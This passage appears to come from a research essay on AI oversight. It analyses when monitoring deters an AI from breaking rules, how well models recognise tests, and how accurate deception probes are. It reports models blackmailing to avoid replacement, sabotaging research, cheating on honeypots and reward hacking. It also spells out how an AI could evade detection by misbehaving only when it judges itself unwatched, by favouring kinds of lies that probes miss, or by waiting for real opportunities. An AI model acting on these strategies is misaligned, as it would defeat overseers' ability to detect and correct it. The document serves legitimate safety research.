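Suppose the overseer monitors half of all cases with a J of 0.8, and the stake ratio is 0.2. An AI that can't tell which cases are monitored has a w of 0.5. Since 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is more than the stake ratio, it should always comply.

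Now suppose the AI can spot monitoring with an accuracy q of 90%, for monitored and unmonitored cases alike. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a case is monitored even though it looks unwatched is

w = a(1 − q) / (a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q)

Out of 100 cases, 50 look unwatched, and 5 of those are monitored, so w is 0.1. The AI's best strategy in these cases is to break the rule, because 0.1 × 0.8 is only 0.08. When a case looks watched, w is 0.9 and its best strategy is to comply. The overseer's detector is as good as before, but the AI now breaks the rule half the time.

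So the AI's own accuracy also has a break-even point, which is 75% in this example. Below that, w stays above 0.25 even when a case looks unwatched, and that is enough to deter the AI.

| Overseer's policy | AI accuracy at which deterrence starts to fail |
|---|---|
| Monitor half of cases, J of 0.8, stake ratio of 0.2 | 75% |
| Same, with a perfect detector | 80% |
| Same, with the stake ratio cut to 0.05 | 94% |
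| Same, with 90% of cases monitored | 96% |

Improving the detector helps least, because the AI misbehaves only where it expects to find no detector at all.

### How well models recognise tests

Most research on this subject measures evaluation awareness, an AI system's ability to tell tests from real use. Researchers typically show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. They score the answers by AUROC, the probability that the model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random transcript from real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1.

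In 2025, Needham and colleagues built the first benchmark dedicated to measuring whether models can tell when they are being tested, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest scores among nine leading models were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of AI agents at work. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

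Li and colleagues then tested 12 newer models on 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Recognition also seems to improve with model size, and *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that it does so along a power law.

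We can convert an AUROC to an accuracy if the model's ratings of tests and of real use follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.76 then corresponds to 69% accuracy and 0.89 to 81%, which fall on either side of the 75% threshold above.

An AI that falls below the threshold may still break the rule, because it can be unsure on average but confident about some cases. With the stakes above, an AI with an AUROC of 0.76 does best by breaking the rule only when it is at least 75% sure that nobody is watching. It would then break the rule in about 27% of unwatched cases and 5% of watched ones. With an AUROC of 0.89, it would do so in about 59% of unwatched cases and 7% of watched ones.

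Many standard tests are much easier to recognise than these scores suggest. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work. They also searched its written reasoning for signs that it suspected an alignment test, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. They simulated deployment using OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations with a new reply.

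| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Suspicion voiced in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 100% | 1.2% |

Across all the traditional tests, including ones for coding and mathematics, GPT-5.2 recognised at least 98.9% of cases as tests. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

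If half of an AI's cases were tests this recognisable, a case that looked real would have only about a 1% chance of being a test. If the overseer watched only tests, a J of 0.8 would then deter only acts that gain the AI less than 0.9% of what it would lose.

The last column of the table shows that a model can recognise a test without saying so. GPT-5.2 recognised every reward-hacking test when asked, but voiced suspicion in only 1.2% of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds similar levels of voiced suspicion in real use and in most of Beam's safety tests, but warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Researchers can also look for signs of awareness in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on this activity in six models and could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six,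 with an AUROC above 0.7.

How well a model recognizes a test depends on the test as well as on the model. The UK AI Security Institute built a more realistic test environment by copying the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff used it to repeat tasks from their own coding sessions. They then showed models a real transcript and a repeated one, and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. AUROC measures how often the test is correctly picked from such a pair, so 62% is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.62.

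But the models still recognised tests in which they had a chance to sabotage safety research. They often described these situations as more sensitive and higher-stakes than the ordinary coding sessions. Souly and colleagues distinguish this task-driven awareness from environment-driven awareness, which comes from unconvincing users or tools. Better engineering can reduce environment-driven awareness, but task-driven awareness may be partly unavoidable because nobody yet uses models for some of the tasks that worry testers most.

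### Whether models act on the belief

In 2025, Anthropic added a notice to its blackmail scenario telling Claude Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in a real deployment, and that it should consider which before proceeding. The results of 500 runs were:

| What Opus 4 concluded | Share of runs | Blackmailed |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It was an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
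| No conclusion | 13.8% | Not reported |

We would expect this from an AI that misbehaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. But the correlation doesn't prove that Opus 4 was being strategic. Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, so we can't be sure that Opus 4 believed what it wrote.

Anthropic also did not assign the beliefs at random. The model reached its own conclusion in each run, and whatever caused that conclusion could also have affected the blackmail. For example, if the model took the story seriously from the start, it might have been more likely both to call it real and to resist the shutdown. The belief and the blackmail would then be correlated without one causing the other, like smoking and cancer in the lesion problem. The audit-odds study gives some reason to suspect this, since Opus 4 hardly changed its behaviour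 when the prompt itself described the scenario as an evaluation.

The notice itself also seems to have greatly reduced blackmail. Without the notice, Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% of runs when it faced only the threat of replacement, and in 96% when its goals also conflicted with the company's. With the notice, the overall rate was at most 30%, even if every run that reached no conclusion ended in blackmail. The possibility of a test may have deterred the model, or the instruction to deliberate may have made it more careful.

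Experiments that directly change a model's belief about whether it is being tested are better evidence. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed the internal features associated with suspecting a test, the model voiced suspicion less often and misbehaved more.

Telling a newer model that it is being tested may change its behaviour, even if the prompt does so in a single sentence. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a test that offers an easy opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

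Hsu and Arnesen (2026), however, found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that telling agents they were being evaluated did not significantly change their scores. Telling them what the test was for did, and a correct description moved scores in the opposite direction from a wrong one. This might explain the Fable result, since a line about measuring "agent behaviour" gives some information about the test's purpose. It also fits badly with strategic deterrence, because an agent trying to avoid getting caught should respond to simply being told that it is being evaluated. An agent trying to give the expected answer would also need to know what the examiner wants.

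Suspicion doesn't always improve behaviour either. In the sabotage scenario from Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 12 of its 20 runs. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12, and in 4 of the other 8. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which voiced awareness had a limited effect on behaviour. The hints of human review in the UK study had a similarly limited effect.

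Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests that awareness of being tested now often affects what the model does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed audit transcripts, and a judge model scored them. The judge found that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the card gives little information about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how to correct the card's other results.

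Models can learn to reason about being tested even when developers are training them for something else. OpenAI found that o3 and later models did this more over the course of training meant to improve their capabilities.

### Why good behaviour in tests can mislead

The AI with 90% accuracy breaks the rule in 90% of unwatched cases but only 10% of watched ones. An overseer who assumed the two rates were equal would underestimate the unwatched rate by a factor of nine.

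An AI's ability to tell when it is being watched can make tests less informative even while it improves behaviour. Suppose the overseer watches only 10% of cases, with the same J and stake ratio. An AI that can't tell which cases are watched does best by always breaking the rule, since 0.1 × 0.8 is less than 0.2. An AI that can tell with 90% accuracy does best by complying whenever a case looks watched, so it breaks the rule in 82% of cases instead of all of them. But the rate of rule-breaking the overseer sees falls from 100% to 10%.

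The more tests an AI recognises, the weaker the evidence from a clean record. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model misbehaves whenever it believes it is in real use. If such a model would recognise 90% of tests, 20 clean tests in a row lower that probability to 1.3%. If it would recognise 99%, they lower it only to about 8%. If some feature lets it recognise every test in the set, clean results are no evidence against this kind of misbehaviour, however many there are.

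Souly and colleagues faced this problem in interpreting their own results. They found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, or GPT-5. A judge model flagged a few runs, but the ones that people reviewed were all false alarms. This is good evidence against models that sabotage research at every opportunity. It is weaker evidence against a model that would do so only when highly confident of not being caught, because the Claude models could tell these scenarios from real use. (The researchers didn't run that comparison on GPT-5.)

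Developers also can't judge a model's awareness of being tested by how often it mentions tests. With written reasoning turned on, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17% of cases, compared with 36% for Sonnet 4.5. But when asked directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling the sabotage scenarios from real use.

Fable 5.2 may look better in tests than it is. It cheated in about 10% of runs on peralice's honeypot benchmark, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model, Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that it lied and exploited weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5.

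Tests can also make models look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models on safety-relevant decisions, such as how to respond to a warning or restriction during a long task. All six did better in real use than in tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. So a developer can't just adjust test results on the assumption that real behaviour will be worse.

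### What indistinguishable tests would require

The simplest way to make a test look like real use is to build it from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of simulated deployment transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. If half of an AI's cases were simulations of this quality, w would stay at 50% even after the AI judged that a case looked real, so the AI in the first example should comply.

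This is harder for agents, which read files, run programs and send requests over networks. The developer can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, since it might cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They made the responses more realistic by giving this model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed another model a real session and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had them. A rate of 50% would mean that the model couldn't tell the two apart.

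Even perfect copies of past sessions would leave gaps:

- A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.
- Old conversations don't cover what a new model can do for the first time, such as using a new tool.
- The best material is private, so outside testers have to rely on public collections of conversations, which gave less accurate forecasts.

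However realistic a test is, it has to be safe, whereas a useful deployment gives the AI some power to affect the world. An AI could therefore behave well until it had an opportunity that no developer would risk offering in a test. It could also wait for evidence that is hard to fake, such as months of news from after its release. It would need to recognise only one opportunity that was clearly real and worth taking, even if it couldn't generally tell real use from a test.

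Overseers can partly solve this problem by monitoring real use, because an AI that knows a case is real still can't tell whether it is being watched. If the overseer monitors a random 30% of real cases without revealing which ones, an AI that recognises every test still faces a w of 0.3 in deployment. With a J of 0.8, the product wJ is 0.24, which is just enough to deter an act with a stake ratio of 0.2.

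## How accurate present detectors and forecasts of AI behaviour are

The overseer needs a detector with a J of at least 0.67 to deter that act while monitoring 30% of real cases. Some published detectors reach this on lies that resemble their training examples, but can do no better than chance on other lies.

### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every word (or piece of a word) as a list of thousands of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for the word. The average of these scores across an answer is its deception score. A probe needs very little computing power, because the model has already produced the numbers, and it might detect a lie that can't be detected from the text alone.

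Researchers find a probe's weights from examples of honesty and deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues placed the same true facts after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, then fitted weights that separated the two sets of activations (described in von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, 2026). They tested the probe in situations where a model deceives without being told to, such as insider trading, according to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026).

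A score becomes a flag only when someone chooses a cut-off. Take a probe with an AUROC of 0.90, and suppose its scores for lies and for honest answers follow bell curves of equal width. Lowering the cut-off catches more lies but also flags more honest answers:

| Honest answers flagged | Lies flagged | J |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 0.29 |
| 5% | 57% | 0.52 |
| 10% | 70% | 0.60 |
| 18% | 82% | 0.64 |
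| 40% | 94% | 0.54 |

This probe deters most when its cut-off is set to flag 18% of honest answers. Researchers usually choose a cut-off that flags only 1% of answers to ordinary requests, because a rate of 18% would produce more false alarms than anyone could investigate. The stricter cut-off reduces this probe's J by more than half.

It is also easy to set the cut-off wrongly, as in the discrepancy that Cooney and colleagues found in the 2025 code. The code set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of the scores of individual words, pooled from all the ordinary answers, although the detector scores each whole answer by its average. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly change the hit rate.

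### Results on prompted lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in some tests, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Subtracting the false alarm rate gives a J of 0.94 to 0.98. If the overseer scores every answer, a probe that accurate would deter almost any lie from which the model gains less than it would lose by being flagged. The corrected result, a J of 0.72, comes from a role-playing test.

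Many later papers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the hit rate and the share of honest answers that the detector leaves unflagged. A balanced accuracy of B corresponds to a J of 2B − 1, so at 0.5 the detector does no better than chance.

Cooney and colleagues tested three lie detectors on trivia questions, using 64 prompts that encourage lying and 64 that encourage honesty. Two of the detectors were probes. The third was a classifier that uses the model's probability of saying yes to each of 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, asked after its answer. On two recent Qwen models, the detectors had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85, which correspond to a Youden's J of 0.62 to 0.70.

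Across 31 models, detection worked better on the more capable ones. This was especially clear for the judge model that reads the transcript, including any written reasoning. The judge's J was 0.96 for Kimi K2.6 but only 0.06 for Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that doesn't reason in writing before it answers.

### Results on unfamiliar lies

Cooney and colleagues also fine-tuned 13 models to conceal something. One kind treats the user as a woman, using feminine grammar when it translates her sentences into French, but denies knowing her gender if she asks. On the 13 models, J fell from 0.70 to 0.04 for a probe built by Goldowsky-Dill's method, from 0.62 to 0.30 for the probe that asks whether the model lied, and from 0.70 to 0 for the classifier with unrelated questions.

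Part of the drop came from the choice of cut-off. The probe with a J of 0.04 still had an AUROC of 0.75. If its scores followed bell curves, the best cut-off would give a J of about 0.37, but an overseer would need known examples of this kind of lie to find that cut-off.

The judge model did best, with a J of 0.64. It had an advantage because the researchers kept only lies where the written reasoning clearly revealed the hidden belief.

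Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider range of lies, using 72,863 replies from four open-weight models. In one dataset, described in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a model picks a wrong answer to a question about biosecurity or cybersecurity because the user seems to have harmful plans. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions performed near chance on most of the datasets.

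In the hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The benchmark's probe for Llama had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually gave honest replies higher deception scores than lies. A similar probe on a different layer ranked the replies well but caught none of the lies at the standard cut-off.

These lies are hard to detect because "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows the answer. A detector could score an AUROC of 0.916 on this dataset by flagging every denial, without reading any activations. Such a detector would penalise a model for honestly admitting ignorance.

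Al Zami and colleagues tried to detect whether a model knows the answer to a question. They inserted the same denial of knowledge into the model's replies to questions it could answer and questions nobody could answer, then compared the activations. The resulting detector distinguished lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third.

They also set a separate cut-off for each dataset, so that the detector flagged 1% of the honest answers in it. This measures deterrence better than a false alarm rate for ordinary requests, because a model deciding whether to lie compares lying with being honest in the same situation. None of the six detectors they tested this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

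With a penalty of 20 points, as in the earlier examples, the reported results would deter these gains:

| Detector | Lies | J | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe, as first reported | Several tests | 0.94–0.98 | 18.8–19.6 points |
| 2025 probe, corrected | Role-play | 0.72 | 14.4 points |
| Two probes and unrelated questions | Prompted lies | 0.62–0.70 | 12.4–14 points |
| Judge reading the reasoning | Models trained to lie | 0.64 | 12.8 points |
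| Best of six detectors | Liars' Bench | 0.46 | 9.2 points |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Models trained to lie | 0.30 | 6 points |
| Probe using the 2025 method | Models trained to lie | 0.04 | 0.8 points |
| Unrelated questions | Models trained to lie | 0 | None |

A lie worth 10 points would pay against any of the last four.

### What probes detect instead of lies

A probe can learn any difference between its honest and dishonest examples. Von Klinski and colleagues asked models to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers to factual questions. Most earlier probes separated the characters' false answers from the ordinary assistant's true ones, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But only the false answers came with a prompt that described a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting that prompt.

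When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the character prompt, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.44 for one of Goldowsky-Dill's probes and from 0.90 to 0.33 for the "Did you lie?" probe. In another test, the researchers asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes tended to score the wrong answer as more honest, apparently because that answer followed the formatting instruction.

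Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples that included instructions to answer incorrectly, so that following instructions no longer coincided with telling the truth. The probe scored 0.976 on Llama when both kinds of answer followed the character prompt, which would allow a J of about 0.84 if the scores follow bell curves. They warn that the probe may still rely on other misleading cues they haven't tested.

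Training a separate probe for each kind of deception has had mixed results. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the probe designed for a given kind was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases.

### How do we know that a model is lying?

Measuring a detector's hit rate requires examples known to be lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have enough examples of the most important kind, in which a model deliberately creates a false belief to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers after a trigger phrase may only be responding by reflex, like an opossum playing dead.

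Role-play also makes it unclear what counts as a lie. In one test, a model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. Von Klinski and colleagues count a false statement made in character as a lie if the ordinary assistant would contradict it. Smith and colleagues doubt that such a model is trying to deceive anyone. A detector's hit rate can therefore depend on which definition of lying the researchers use.

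A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then had great difficulty convincing it otherwise. Gemini's claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

Wrong labels limit the J that even a perfect detector can score. Cooney and colleagues used a model to check the labels on Llama's answers in the Liars' Bench dataset on dangerous questions. The model's labels differed from the dataset's for 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If the model's labels were all correct, a perfect detector would flag only 66% of the labelled lies and would also flag 13% of the answers labelled honest, so its measured J would be 0.53.

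Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing detectors only on lies that a model admits to in its written reasoning. But as Cooney and colleagues point out, proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Tests therefore tend to leave out the lies that are hardest to detect.

### Why most flags may be false alarms

Suppose a model lies in 1 of every 1,000 answers, and the overseer uses the detector with a 73.2% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate. In 100,000 answers, the detector flags 73 of the 100 lies and 999 of the 99,900 honest answers, so only 7% of its flags are correct.

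Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.07% would make about half of the flags correct, but it would raise J only from 0.72 to 0.73. This would make almost no difference to a risk-neutral model that loses the same amount from any flag, but it determines whether the overseer can use the flags. Without this reduction, if staff can investigate only 100 of the 1,072 flags, chosen at random, and penalise only the lies they confirm, a lie has a 6.8% chance of being punished. The detector then deters only lies that gain the model less than 6.8% of what it would lose if punished.

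A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a reviewing model reads the flagged answers and confirms 90% of the real lies and 1% of the false alarms. Staff would then have 76 flags to investigate, 66 of them correct. J falls slightly, to 0.66, because the reviewer misses some lies that the probe caught, but staff can follow up every flag. This assumes that the reviewer doesn't mistake the same honest answers for lies as the probe does.

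When the probe deters the model from lying, a smaller share of its flags are correct. If the model lies only once in 10,000 answers, that share is just 0.7%. Staff who judge the probe by this figure might conclude that it has stopped working.

### Monitors in use

OpenAI uses recorded incidents and simulated attacks to test the system that monitors its internal agents. It also audits current internal traffic and has red teams try to get around the system. Testing only on recorded incidents could make a monitor look more accurate than it is, because those incidents include only misbehaviour that somebody noticed.

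Monitors that read a model's reasoning may become less effective. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A judge model that catches 80% of the lies that show up in the reasoning, and none of the others, would catch 80% of all lies if every lie showed up there, but only 40% if half of them did.

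Anthropic is therefore developing tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One describes activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct them from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

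The training rewards descriptions for allowing a good reconstruction, not directly for being true, so a readable description can still be wrong. Lindsey says that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Monitors may work better when they look for one specific kind of misconduct. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells monitoring tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

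### Forecasting what a model will do

The simplest way to forecast a model's behaviour is to ask it. Cooney and colleagues questioned Llama 3.3 70B and a version of it trained to exploit flaws in how another model scores its answers. On 11 of the questions, including one about whether it would exploit such a flaw even if this went against users' wishes, the trained version could answer honestly only by confessing. It confessed on 3 of these, while the original model falsely confessed on 4. These answers give a J of −0.09, but 11 questions are too few to distinguish this from zero.

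Two newer Qwen models had false confession rates of at most 2.5% in a related test, compared with Llama's 17.5% to 20%. This lowers the false alarm rate, but a model that is hiding something can still deny it.

Another language model could also make the forecast. If it can't run a copy of the target model, it has to rely on information about similar models. Its forecast could then be right about most of the target's behaviour and still miss a goal that only the target has.

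OpenAI's simulated deployments avoid this problem by running the new model itself, but they forecast only rates. Even an accurate forecast of 2 failures per 100,000 conversations has a J of 0 for any particular conversation, because the forecast is the same whatever the model does in that conversation.

Forecasts can also miss new kinds of failure. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real-world use, and proposes finding them from users' reactions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

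### How many tests prove a hit rate

If a detector misses a share m of lies, the chance that it catches n independent lies in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. At a miss rate of 1%, it would catch 300 in a row only 4.9% of the time. A tester who sees no misses in 300 trials can therefore be about 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. After n trials with no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n.

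| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed with no misses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single miss raises the number of trials needed for the 1% limit to about 470.

An overseer needs a hit rate above 99% to deter an AI from a decisive act that would gain it 99 times what it could lose, and about 300 trials without a miss could be enough to show that rate. Deterring the risk-neutral AI offered $394 to cooperate is much harder, because the monitor must miss no more than one rebellion in five billion, and showing that would take about 15 billion trials.

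The trials must also be independent. Cooney and colleagues' set of prompted lies and honest answers has about 5,000 samples, but the lies come from only 64 different prompts. If a detector's success depends entirely on the prompt, the test contains 64 independent trials, and even a perfect score would show only that the miss rate is below about 4.6%.

Even this assumes that the model lies in the same way during the test as in real use. Cooney and colleagues warn that a capable model might recognise that researchers are testing a lie detector, tell lies that are easy to catch, and save subtler ones for deployment. The measured hit rate would then be accurate for the lies in the test but far too high for those in deployment, and running more trials would not correct the error.

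## What happens when an AI is trained against its detector

Developers can use a lie detector to train a model as well as to monitor it. If training penalises the lies the detector flags, the model may become honest, or it may keep lying in ways the detector misses. In the second case, training makes the detector's published hit rate out of date, just as announcing a predictor's accuracy in Newcomb's problem can make the figure wrong.

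Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested how accurate a detector must be for training to produce an honest model. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with one honest and one deceptive answer. The prompt for each question includes background facts, some of them sensitive. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The honest answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. Since the facts are in the prompt, the researchers know which answers are lies.

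The experiment imitates a developer who gets feedback from two kinds of people. Cheap labellers don't notice lies and prefer them to the truth, while expensive labellers recognise lies and reject them. A linear probe, fitted on 5% of the data, decides which answers go to the expensive labellers. Cundy and Gleave simulated both kinds of labeller with fixed rewards:

- 2 for a lie that the probe misses
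- 1 for an honest answer, flagged or not
- −1 for a lie that the probe flags

### A break-even hit rate of one third

If the probe's hit rate is h, a lie earns −1 with probability h and 2 otherwise, which averages 2 − 3h. Honesty earns 1, so it is better when h is above 1/3. This threshold is the usual stake ratio, since a lie earns 1 point more than the truth if it isn't flagged, and a flag lowers its reward by 3. The false alarm rate doesn't affect this threshold because the expensive labeller still rewards an honest answer that the probe has flagged.

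A version of the method that takes less work gives every flagged answer −1 without anyone reviewing the flag. An honest answer earns an average of 1 − 2f, where f is the false alarm rate, so the hit rate must exceed (1 + 2f)/3 for honesty to be the best strategy. A false alarm rate of 10% raises that threshold from 33% to 40%.

These sums simplify training, because the model never receives the rewards directly. Cundy and Gleave first use the rewards to set the odds of a random choice between the two answers to each question. Under their formula, a lie the detector misses is chosen over the truth about 73% of the time, and one it flags about 12% of the time. A separate reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and the main model then learns to write answers that score highly.

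The random choices alone would hardly change the threshold. If the reward model couldn't distinguish one lie from another and gave them all the same score, it would score lies below the truth whenever they lost more than half of the comparisons. This happens once the hit rate is above 38%. By either calculation, a probe that catches half of all lies should be good enough.

### What training produced

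Cundy and Gleave trained models in two ways. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes eight answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO is on-policy, meaning the model learns from its own answers. DPO (direct preference optimization) is off-policy and uses only the answers already in the dataset. It makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely.

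| Training | Probe's hit rate | Answers that were lies afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, more than 85% of answers were lies once the hit rate fell below about 75%. An appendix puts the switch nearer 60%, which is still almost twice the calculated threshold. With DPO, lying increased gradually as the probe got worse, and stayed below 25% at realistic hit rates.

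Another language model judged which answers were lies. It agreed with human judges 91% of the time, so the lowest rates in the table may partly reflect its mistakes. Those mistakes are far too few to explain the difference between 8% and 93%.

### The hit rate on the best remaining option

The calculated threshold of one third applies to a model that chooses between telling the truth and telling a typical lie from the dataset. But a model in training can settle on whichever kind of lie works best, so its best strategy depends on how often the probe catches that kind.

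Suppose a probe catches 90% of lies overall, made up of 98% of ordinary lies and only 18% of an unusual kind that makes up a tenth of the dataset. With Cundy and Gleave's rewards,

- an ordinary lie is worth 2 − 3 × 0.98 = −0.94
- an unusual lie is worth 2 − 3 × 0.18 = 1.46
- honesty is worth 1

The best strategy is to tell only unusual lies, even though the average lie is worth −0.7, which is much worse than honesty. Honesty is the best strategy only if the hit rate is above one third for every kind of lie the model could find. More generally, if the stakes differ between options, J must exceed the stake ratio for each option separately.

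This is like the AI that learns that its detector is bad at catching lies about plans, except that here the model needs no information about the detector. Some of the model's attempts will happen to be lies the probe misses, and training reinforces whatever scores well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the same dependence on which answers a model produces. In its experiments on small models, traits that went along with higher reward became more common, but a trait that never appeared in any answer couldn't spread.

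On-policy training gives such lies many chances to appear. If a model tells an undetected lie in 1% of its answers, it will tell about 1,500 over the 150,000 answers in one of Cundy and Gleave's GRPO runs. DPO doesn't let the model try out lies of its own, so its results are closer to the average preference in the data. With an 82% hit rate, the simulated labellers prefer the lie in about 23% of pairs, and the DPO model lied in 15% of its answers.

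Random checks are equally likely to catch every kind of lie, so an AI can't learn to tell a safer kind. Cundy and Gleave compare random checks with a probe on a dataset of 120,000 answers, a tenth of which are lies. A probe fitted on only 300 examples would catch 80% of the lies, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Fitting it and reviewing the answers it flags would take 18,000 expensive labels. The same number of labels assigned at random would catch only 15% of the lies, so lying would be the AI's better strategy.

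But a random check is equally likely to catch every kind of lie the labeller can recognise. If the developer could afford to check just over a third of all answers, the calculated threshold would hold even for a model that searches for the best option. A probe can have a much higher hit rate for the same money, but only on lies the model tells before it adapts.

### Why a better probe still helps

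A probe with a fixed cut-off always classifies the same answer the same way, so it catches any particular lie either every time or never. Unless the probe is perfect, some lies always earn the full 2 points, and a model that could find them would do best by lying even if the probe caught 99.9% of all lies. The measured threshold of 60% to 75% must therefore depend on how hard the missed lies are to find, as well as on the rewards.

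The reward model has to learn what missed lies look like, and a better probe leaves it fewer examples. Cundy and Gleave used 58,500 pairs for this stage. A probe with a 57% hit rate misses about 25,000 of the lies in those pairs, one with a 95% hit rate misses about 2,900, and one with a 99% hit rate misses 585. If the reward model can't distinguish missed lies from flagged ones, it gives them all low scores, and the main model has nothing to exploit.

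Honesty that depends on what the reward model has failed to learn may not last as reward models improve. Cundy and Gleave also trained a stronger reward model on the true rewards instead of the random choices. With it, training produced honest models only when the hit rate was above about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model.

### The penalty for drifting

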